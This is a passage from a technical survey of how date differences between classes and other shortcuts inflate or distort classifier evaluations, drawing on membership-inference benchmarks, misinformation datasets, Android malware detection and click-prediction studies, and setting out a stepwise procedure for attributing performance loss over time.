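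The likely reason is that a model has a higher loss on text unlike its training data, and newer text contains new names and topics. On average, 13.9% of the seven-word sequences in the newer Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data. Duan and colleagues report two averages for non-members from the same period as the members, 32.5% and 39.3%. They produced a similar effect without changing the period by keeping only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, which raised the AUROC of the loss attack on Wikipedia from 0.516 to 0.666. The attacks therefore respond to how familiar a text is, which depends partly on its date.

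Duan and colleagues acknowledge that telling old texts from new ones can be useful, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on a particular text. To check whether a model trained on a particular article from 2015, a publisher needs an attack that can distinguish that article from 2015 articles the model didn't train on.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Some newer benchmarks still have a time gap between members and non-members. WikiMIA-24, a 2025 update of WikiMIA, takes its members from before 2017 and its non-members from after 1 March 2024. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, found that a blind classifier had an AUROC of 0.999 on it, compared with 0.998 for the best published attack. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, acknowledge this weakness but use both versions of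 WikiMIA because few other benchmarks work for models with secret training data.

They also built a harder version that compares two versions of the same article, one from the end of 2016 and one from 2024 or later, which keeps the topic the same. Their attack on GPT-4o, which compares the model's continuations of a text with the original, had an AUROC of 0.83 on WikiMIA-24 and 0.55 on the harder set. This drop may not come entirely from removing the date cue. GPT-4o's training data run to late 2023, so they may include intermediate versions of an article that share many sentences with the supposed non-member. Some date cue also remains, since Emelyanov and colleagues reached 0.577 on the harder set with a blind classifier, compared with 0.640 for the best attack.

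Image benchmarks can have the same problem, and *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) lists collection at different times as one source of their bias. On a set of Flickr photographs, the blind classifier of Emelyanov and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.942 for the best published attack. These scores don't show whether the photographs could be told apart because of their dates or some other difference.

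Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers chose the training data at random from a larger collection, so that the texts left out have the same dates as those included. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) instead matched the two classes after the fact. They searched the published training data of the OLMo 2 models for texts whose word frequencies resembled those of the non-members and, where dates were available, whose dates had the same average and spread. In the set of academic papers, the two classes' average dates differ by one day. A blind word-count classifier had an average AUROC of 0.50, so the matching worked, at least for single words.

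The best attack on this benchmark reached 0.68, far below the scores on WikiMIA-24. On OLMo-Detect, the more effective attacks averaged 0.86 on three sets of purpose-written mathematics problems and 0.59 on everything else, so models leave some evidence of what they trained on. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in summarising earlier research as showing that attacks do "no better than random" once both classes have the same distribution.

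Shi and colleagues also replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones. This changed AUROCs by up to 0.42, raising some and lowering others. On web pages about mathematics, the AUROC of an attack based on the loss alone rose by 0.29, while that of an attack that divides the loss by the text's compressed size fell by 0.31. A mismatch between the classes can therefore make a working attack look useless as well as make a useless one look effective. The random members differed in quality, date and vocabulary, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of dates.

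Another control keeps the attack and the texts but changes the model. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats each test on a model trained on none of the data. Any success on that model must come from differences between the datasets, so only accuracy above that level counts as evidence. This is a closer comparison than word counts, because the attack can use the same kinds of cue in both tests.

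### Misinformation datasets that the date gives away

Misinformation datasets can have the same flaw when researchers collect true and false posts at different times. *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (2021) introduced a quick check, an identifier probe for time that used a random forest trained on only the first digits of each tweet's ID. Twitter bases the ID on when the tweet was posted, so those digits indicate the date.

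On Twitter 15, which has four classes of equal size, random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 25%. The first two digits gave 72.1% and the first three 80.1%, compared with 91.0% for the best published classifier. Two digits identified non-rumours almost perfectly, with an F1 of 99.4%. The dataset's rumours came from fact-checking sites, and its non-rumours were unrelated tweets.

A text classifier doesn't receive these digits, so it can use the date only if the words reveal it, as they often do in Twitter 15. "Clinton" occurs in 28 tweets and "Trump" in 44, mostly because of the 2016 US presidential campaign, and none of those tweets is labeled "true" or "false". A classifier can therefore rule out two of the four classes from either name alone, regardless of what the tweet says about the candidate.

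Thibault and colleagues later applied the check to 19 datasets, using only items labelled true or false. Their random forest received either the first three digits of the tweet's number or the number of days since the dataset's first item. A score near 50% means the date does little to separate true items from false ones.

| Result | Macro-F1 from the date alone, in percent |
|---|---|
| Clear failure | BanFakeNews 98.3, Twitter 16 95.9, ISOT 87.7, Twitter 15 85.6, TI-CNN 78.1, Rumors 74.2, MediaEval 72.2 |
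| Weaker failure | ClaimsKG 62.3, FibVID 62.2, X-Fact 61.5 |
| Pass | LIAR-New 53.7, FA-KES 50.1, FakeCovid 49.9, CoAID 48.3, AntiVax 46.8, Covid-19-disinformation 46.5, CMU-MisCOV19 45.6, WICO 40.7, DeFaktS 37.4 |

Some of the passes are weak evidence. In CoAID, 93.5% of items are true. A classifier that labels everything true has an F1 of 96.6% for that class and zero for the other. The average is 48.3%, exactly the reported score. The random forest may have done this, and a moderate link between date and label would not have changed its decisions. FakeCovid has the same problem, since about 99% of its items are false. AUROC would be more sensitive here because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

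The 2021 study found some link in CoAID's tweets, with a score of 49.5% against 35.1% for random guessing. It found the same in PolitiFact (77.3% against 50.1%) and GossipCop (66.2% against 49.9%), two collections of tweets about fact-checked articles. In PHEME, using three digits gave a score of 43.5% against 26.8%, which is better than chance but still poor. Only in WNUT-2020, a set of tweets about the pandemic, was the score no better than random guessing, at 51.4% for both.

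### What each split does with the date

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 texts of class A, spread evenly over 2015 and 2016, and 1,000 of class B, spread evenly over 2023 and 2024. A classifier learns to tell roughly when a text was written, and nothing else. The table shows how it does when 20% of the texts go into the test set.

| Design | Test set | Accuracy of the date rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | About 200 of each class, from all four years | 100% |
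| Single cut date | 400 of class B, all from 2024 | 100% |
| Separate cut date for each class | 200 of class A from late 2016, 200 of class B from late 2024 | 100% |
| Both classes sampled from the same periods | 200 of each class, with the same dates | 50% |

The random split can't expose the date rule because the training and test sets have the same gap in dates between the classes. With a single cut date, the test set contains only class B, so AUROC is undefined and the score of 100% is meaningless, since a program that always answers B would match it. Moving the cut date back to 2020 would be worse because the training set would contain only class A.

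Verma's time-ordered test set from ISOT contained both real and fake articles, but so few were fake that a late date still strongly predicted the label "real".

A separate cut date for each class puts both classes in the test set but leaves them years apart. Any rule that separates them at a date between 2017 and 2022 still classifies every test example correctly. A date rule does worse if the classes partly overlap in time, as in the earlier example of rumours from January to June and other posts from May to October. The last fifth of the rumours falls between late May and the end of June, when all the training examples are other posts. The date rule gets all of these rumours wrong and the later posts of the other class right, so its accuracy is 50%.

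The same design can therefore preserve the date cue or make it mislead the classifier, depending on how far apart in time the classes are. This may have contributed to BERT's steep fall on Twitter 16, where the random forest check separates true from false rumours almost perfectly by date alone. The effect also depends on how long the telltale words stay in use. "Trump" can mark a whole year, while the name of a crashed plane may mark only a week.

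Sampling both classes from the same periods removes the cue at its source. The condition is that the date says nothing about the label:

P(label | period) = P(label), for every period

Researchers can make the classes cover the same periods by discarding texts from periods with only one class and balancing the rest, or by collecting replacement texts. For misinformation, the 2021 study recommends keeping the fake tweets and replacing the real ones with others from about the same time, because real tweets are easier to find. A random split of the new dataset then no longer gives an advantage to a classifier that predicts the class from the date, and a split at a single date leaves both classes on each side.

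For membership inference, researchers can't match the periods by collecting newer members, because text written after the model's training cutoff can't have been in its training data. The non-members have to come from before the cutoff, which is easiest if the model's developers set some texts aside at random before training.

The periods must also be short enough, as the arXiv papers from neighbouring months show, and the researchers must match the right date. One benchmark takes both members and non-members from Project Gutenberg, an online library, using books first published between 1850 and 1910. But the library added the members before February 2019 and the non-members later, and in between it changed the format of the links at the start of each book. Using such clues, Das and colleagues identified 55.1% of members at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 18.8% for the best attack. They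 still identified 16.6% using only the text of the books.

Matching the classes by date leaves other shortcuts in place. In Twitter 16, the word "Steve" almost always comes with the label "false", because the dataset contains 17 exact or close copies of one false story about Steve Jobs. Adding real tweets from the same week would remove the date cue, but the name would still predict the label just as well unless some of those tweets also mentioned a Steve.

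## How to design a test that attributes the loss to a shortcut

Matching the dates of two classes removes one kind of shortcut before training starts. When a classifier has already lost points on later data, researchers have to find the cause, and in most of the cases so far several things changed at once. They can separate the causes with a series of tests, each differing as little as possible from an earlier one.

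### Six steps

1. Score the classifier under a random split. If it does badly here, it has overfitted or never learned the task, which may already explain a low score on later data.
2. Split at random again, but keep each group (all examples of one threat, event, publisher or recording session) on one side. A drop from the first score shows how much the classifier gained from near-copies and other familiar material, regardless of dates.
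3. Split by date, still keeping groups whole, with as many training examples as in step 2 and the same class shares in the test set. This rules out a smaller training set and a change in class priors. Every class in the test set also needs training examples, or new classes could cause the loss. If researchers can't choose the test examples freely, a prior-matched score can correct for class shares afterwards.
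4. Compare each class's scores in steps 2 and 3. An average can hide complete failure on a rare class, and a loss confined to one class suggests a cause specific to it, such as a change in how people label it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with several cut dates. This shows whether the loss came from one unusual period, such as the burst of false alarms in Boffa's firewall data.
6. Remove the suspected tokens, or swap them for tokens that go with another class, and run steps 2 and 3 again. The dates, groups and class shares stay the same, so a change in the gap comes from the edit. Deleting equally common tokens at random shows how much of the change comes from losing text of any kind.

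A gap that remains after the first five steps probably reflects a difference between the periods, but not necessarily a shortcut. Later examples may be harder, which a backward split can check, or a meaningful cue may have become less reliable. Only the sixth step tests particular tokens, and identifier probes can help choose which fields to test first.

The sixth step is worth running even when there is no gap. In the 90/80 example where the token keeps its link with the label, the time-ordered split shows no gap, but retraining without the token lowers accuracy by 10 points in both periods. Scores alone can't determine whether the token is a shortcut, because that depends on what the label means.

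### An invented example

Suppose a bank trains a classifier to sort customers' messages into two equally common classes, fraud and billing errors. During the training years, thieves steal card details from a few shops, so messages that name those shops mostly concern fraud. Later, the same shops change their payment systems and start charging people twice. In each split, the bank puts all of a customer's messages in either the training set or the test set.

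| Messages | Accuracy, group-disjoint random split | Accuracy, time-ordered split | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.88 | 0.70 | 18 points |
| Retrained and tested without shop names | 0.84 | 0.78 | 6 points |

Removing the names lowers the score by 4 points within the original period and raises it by 8 points, from 0.70 to 0.78, on later messages, so the gap shrinks by 12 points. The rise on later messages is the most telling result. The classifier did better with less information, so the names must have been causing errors.

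A smaller gap alone would be weaker evidence. If the scores without names had been 0.76 and 0.70, the gap would also have been 6 points, but the names would have been useless on later messages instead of harmful. If the scores without names had been 0.84 and 0.66, the gap would still have been 18 points because the names helped equally in both periods. The names couldn't then explain the loss, though they might still be a shortcut.

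The remaining 6 points could come from shortcuts the bank hasn't thought of or from real changes in fraud. Retraining can also hide part of the names' effect, because the new classifier may use other words associated with the same shops, such as street names.

The bank needs enough test messages to trust the result. With 1,000 messages in each test set, the 12-point change has a margin of error of about 5 points if the four scores are independent. With 100, the margin is about 15 points, so the change could be due to chance.

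### Finding patterns and checking that a classifier uses them

The sixth step requires a list of suspected shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the search for them and then test whether a classifier relies on the ones they find. Their main example is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

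A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. One such pattern might be that the second sentence contains "never". The method keeps a pattern only if its link with a label is statistically significant in one part of the data and again in another.

That link shows only that the data contain a possible shortcut. To test whether the classifier uses it, the method first checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. A language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly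 after the edit, the method counts the pattern as a shortcut the classifier uses.

The search produced ten patterns for MNLI, of which BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Neither model used the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", even though this pattern multiplied the odds of a contradiction by about ten. A strong correlation in the data is therefore not enough to show that a classifier has learned a shortcut.

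The method tested 13 word patterns on two sets of film reviews and found that BERT exploited none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right answer, because the task is about words of praise and blame. But the test may partly guarantee this result. If an edit removes "excellent" and the review must stay positive, another favourable word will probably replace it, so the prediction should hardly change even if the classifier relies heavily on such words.

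The correct label survived in 94 of the 100 edits checked, so the edits are mostly sound. But when several patterns occur in one text, the method usually removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each one. The method also can't find topic or style shortcuts that no short program can express, so it would probably miss much of the house style in the ISOT news corpus. Because it doesn't use dates, researchers would still need to remove the confirmed patterns under both the random and time-ordered splits to measure how much of the loss on later data they cause.

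### TESSERACT's rules for malware tests

Malware researchers have had a standard for time-ordered tests since the original version of *TESSERACT*, by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues. It sets three constraints:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- In each test period, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same dates. The same should hold in training.
- The share of malware in the test set must match its share in the real world, which the researchers put at about 10% for Android apps.

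They applied these rules to two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 Android apps. They trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. For comparison, they also used cross-validation, which repeats a random split so that each app is tested once.

| Test design | Malware in training and test | F1, Drebin | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
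| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 10% | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three constraints | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Time-ordered, too much malware | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Breaking the second constraint doubled MaMaDroid's score, probably because the detector could tell old apps from new ones by the Android functions they call. Breaking the third almost eliminated the effect of time. But when 90% of apps are malware, a program that labels every app as malware has an F1 of 0.95, so Drebin's 0.94 is not evidence that it detects malware well.

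The third constraint requires realistic class shares, and attributing a loss requires the same shares in every test. Researchers can meet both requirements by using 10% malware throughout.

The constraints give a realistic estimate of future performance, but they don't identify the cause of a drop. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and cross-validation usually puts some members of each family in the training set. Drebin's 33-point loss therefore combines the effect of new families with the effect of everything else that changed. A random split that assigned each family entirely to either the training set or the test set would separate the two effects.

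To compare detectors over a long period, *TESSERACT* proposes the area under time, or AUT. It takes a score such as F1 for each of N successive test periods and averages the neighbouring pairs:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [F1(k) + F1(k + 1)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

AUT is 1 for a perfect detector. Over 24 months, AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network, although Drebin did better than the network in the first few months. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition that ranks detectors by AUT on four test sets from 2020 to 2022.

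AUT does not show the shape of the decline. A detector whose F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.70 to 0.50 has an AUT of 0.70, and so does one that scores 0.70 throughout. A team that retrains every month would prefer the first. The extended version of *TESSERACT* also supports shorter windows, such as the next three months, which would suit that team better.

A detector can also pass a strict time-ordered test with the help of a shortcut. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) tested six detectors on 18 time-ordered splits of Android apps from 2011 to 2023. They added a deliberately naive classifier that was given only each app's package name, an identifier such as "com.example.notes". It did about as well as the leading detectors, and sometimes better. A good score on later apps is therefore no evidence that a detector recognises malicious behaviour, though this result doesn't prove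 that the six detectors rely on similar clues.

### LAMDA and its successor

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to more than a decade. Their benchmark has 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. They trained detectors on 2013 and 2014 and held out the last month of each year as a baseline. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which builds gradient-boosted trees.

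| Test apps | F1 | AUROC | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 0.996 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 0.741 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 0.780 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Haque and colleagues call the first test i.i.d., but it contains only apps from two Decembers, so it isn't a random split. The difference between the first and second rows is therefore not quite a split gap.

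The decline was also uneven. F1 fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered in 2019–2022 and fell again between 2023 and 2024. Malware was scarce in the data for 2017 and from 2023 onwards, which lowers F1 even if a detector's error rates stay the same. But scarcity can't fully explain the changes, because the fraction of malware that a detector misses doesn't depend on how common malware is. That fraction varied so much within 2016–2017 that it was probably near 20% in one year and 80% in the other.

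From the second period to the third, F1 fell by 12 points while AUROC rose slightly. The detector ranked apps a little better but flagged fewer as malware, so its threshold had become less suitable. The same happens in the 90/80 example when the token disappears. LightGBM's errors would fit that explanation if newer malware lacked features that older malware had, but nobody has tested this by removing those features.

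After LAMDA, an overlapping team built a new dataset of 858,859 apps, described in *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026). It covers each app's code, its runtime behaviour and the calls between its functions. With code features alone, LightGBM's F1 fell from 91.6% on apps from the training period to 40.3% on the nearer test years and 35.7% on the farther ones. With the best combination of features, the scores were 92.6%, 39.7% and 47.9%, so the farthest years weren't always the worst. Reporting the best combination separately for each test makes these combined scores somewhat optimistic.

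New malware families could explain much of the loss on both benchmarks. *AndroTruth* (2025) rules this out for a related task, identifying which family a malicious app belongs to, by using the same families before and after each cut date. One method's accuracy was 11.5% with a 2020 cut and 29.9% with a 2022 cut. Another's was about 3% with a 2020 or 2021 cut and 75.6% with a 2022 cut. A later cut usually leaves more apps for training, which may explain part of these differences, so training size should also stay fixed.

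*Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports striking differences in detection performance between two widely used Android datasets, even though they cover the same period. Testing several cut dates within one dataset wouldn't reveal these differences, so researchers should repeat the procedure on a second dataset where one exists.

### When the choice of dates creates or hides a gap

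Some examples have more than one date. In *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning*, the task is to predict, before a trial starts, whether it will have an unusually high rate of dosing errors. The researchers sorted their 42,112 trials by completion date because a test set of the latest starts would have favoured short trials. They compared the numbers of participants in the training and test sets when sorting by start date and by completion date, but they didn't compare the classifier's scores, so the effect of the choice of date on the split gap is unknown.

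Sorting by completion date can put a trial that ran from 2015 to 2024 in the test set and one that ran from 2019 to 2020 in the training set. The classifier then learns from an outcome that nobody could have known when the test trial began. Another option is to sort by start date but end the test period early enough that nearly all the trials that began in it have finished.

Test results on advertising data can depend heavily on a single day. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) trained models to predict which online adverts people would click, using 40.4 million displays over ten days in October 2014. Liu trained the models on five days and tested them on the next four, then repeated the process with both periods moved one day later. The table shows AUROC for logistic regression, which scored 0.7455 under a random split.

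| Test day | Trained on 21–25 October | Trained on 22–26 October |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | 0.7320 | |
| 27 October | 0.7384 | 0.7457 |
| 28 October | 0.7497 | 0.7517 |
| 29 October | 0.7352 | 0.7368 |
| 30 October | | 0.7277 |

On the first day after training, the split gap was 0.0135 with the earlier cut and −0.0002 with the later one. For two neural networks, the gap was similarly about 0.014 with the earlier cut and within 0.001 of zero with the later one. Training size may explain some of the difference between cuts, because the random-split models had 20% more training examples than the models with the earlier cut but only 1% more than those with the later cut.

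The later cut removed the gap only temporarily, and by 30 October logistic regression was 0.0178 below its random-split score. The most useful comparison is between 28 and 29 October, because both models were tested on those days in full. AUROC fell by about 0.015 from one day to the next, while training one day later raised it by only about 0.002. Most of the variation therefore came from how hard each day was to predict, not from the age of the model.

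A gap can also disappear in one metric but remain in another. Advertisers use the predicted probabilities to set bids, so Liu measured calibration error, the average difference between predicted and actual click rates. With the later cut, logistic regression had almost the same AUROC on the next day as under the random split, but its calibration error was 0.0097 on the next day, compared with 0.0051 under the random split.

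### A matrix of training and test periods

Testing every cut date against every period makes such patterns easier to see. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) divide a dataset into successive periods and train a separate model up to the end of each. They then test every model on every period and put the results in a matrix:

M(i, j) = score of the model trained on periods 1 to i, tested on period j

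When j equals i, the test uses held-out examples from the latest training period. When j is greater than i, the examples come from a later period. Comparing scores for a fixed i shows how one model's performance changes over time. Comparing them for a fixed j shows how different models do on the same period, so differences in test difficulty can't affect the result. If every model does badly on one period, that period is probably hard.

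Holzinger and Colletti summarise the matrix with a single number for decay, the average score where j = i minus the average where j > i. This number can be misleading, because later models train on more data. In the invented matrix below, no model's score falls over time.

| Trained on | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Periods 1–2 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
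| Periods 1–3 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The average where j = i is 80. The three future scores are 70, 70 and 80, which average 73.3, so the formula gives a decay of 6.7 points. The weakest model supplies two of those future scores, and the strongest supplies none. Calculating the loss separately for each model avoids this error, and the paper does so for selected cut dates. Training every model on the same amount of data would also make comparisons between them fairer.

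In one of the paper's datasets, models had to label American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013 as male or female. The accuracy of the best convolutional networks, which analyze an image starting from small local details, fell from about 92.8% to 79.0% on future years. The simplest network's accuracy fell from 69.3% to about 62%. The researchers conclude that the features that make a model accurate within a period are often the first to stop working.

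The scores give only partial support for this. Random guessing gets about 50% here, so the convolutional networks lost about 32% of their advantage over guessing and the simple network about 37%. The convolutional networks were still far more accurate on future years. On abstracts of scientific papers, most models lost about 3 points, whatever their design. The matrix shows when a model fails, but the researchers didn't remove any features, so it can't show whether hairstyles, clothing or image quality caused the losses.

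### Random validation sets

One recent result seems to count against time-ordered splits. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) reports that models did better on later data when researchers ignored dates in part of the procedure. The experiments used TabReD, a benchmark of industry tables in which each row has a date and the task is to predict a category or a number.

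TabReD splits each table by date, with the oldest rows for training, the next for validation and the newest for the final test. Cai and Ye kept the same final test but pooled the older rows and split them at random between training and validation. Across 11 kinds of model, this improved performance on the final test by 2.17% on average.

This result is about how to train and choose a model, not how to measure its performance, so the final test still contains only later data. A validation score from a random split can also be far from the model's performance under new conditions, as it was for DistilBERT on the news corpus.

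The improvement seems to come mainly from training on the newest available rows, which TabReD's original split leaves out. When Cai and Ye let three models train on rows closer to the test period, with the validation and test rows unchanged, performance rose by 1.62%. Making the gap between training and validation more like the gap between training and test added 0.59%.

A time-ordered alternative trains on the newest rows before the cut date and validates on older ones. It improved performance by 2.18%, practically the same as the random split. Its scores were also more stable than the random split's, with a standard deviation on average 17% higher than under TabReD's original split, compared with 154% higher for the random split.

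In the third step of the procedure, a time-ordered split can have the right number of training examples and still leave an unnecessary gap before the test period. Some of the loss that researchers attribute to a changing world or a shortcut would then come from withholding the most recent training data. In TabReD, models that predict by looking up similar training examples had seemed especially vulnerable to changes over time, but they were also among those that gained most from the random division.
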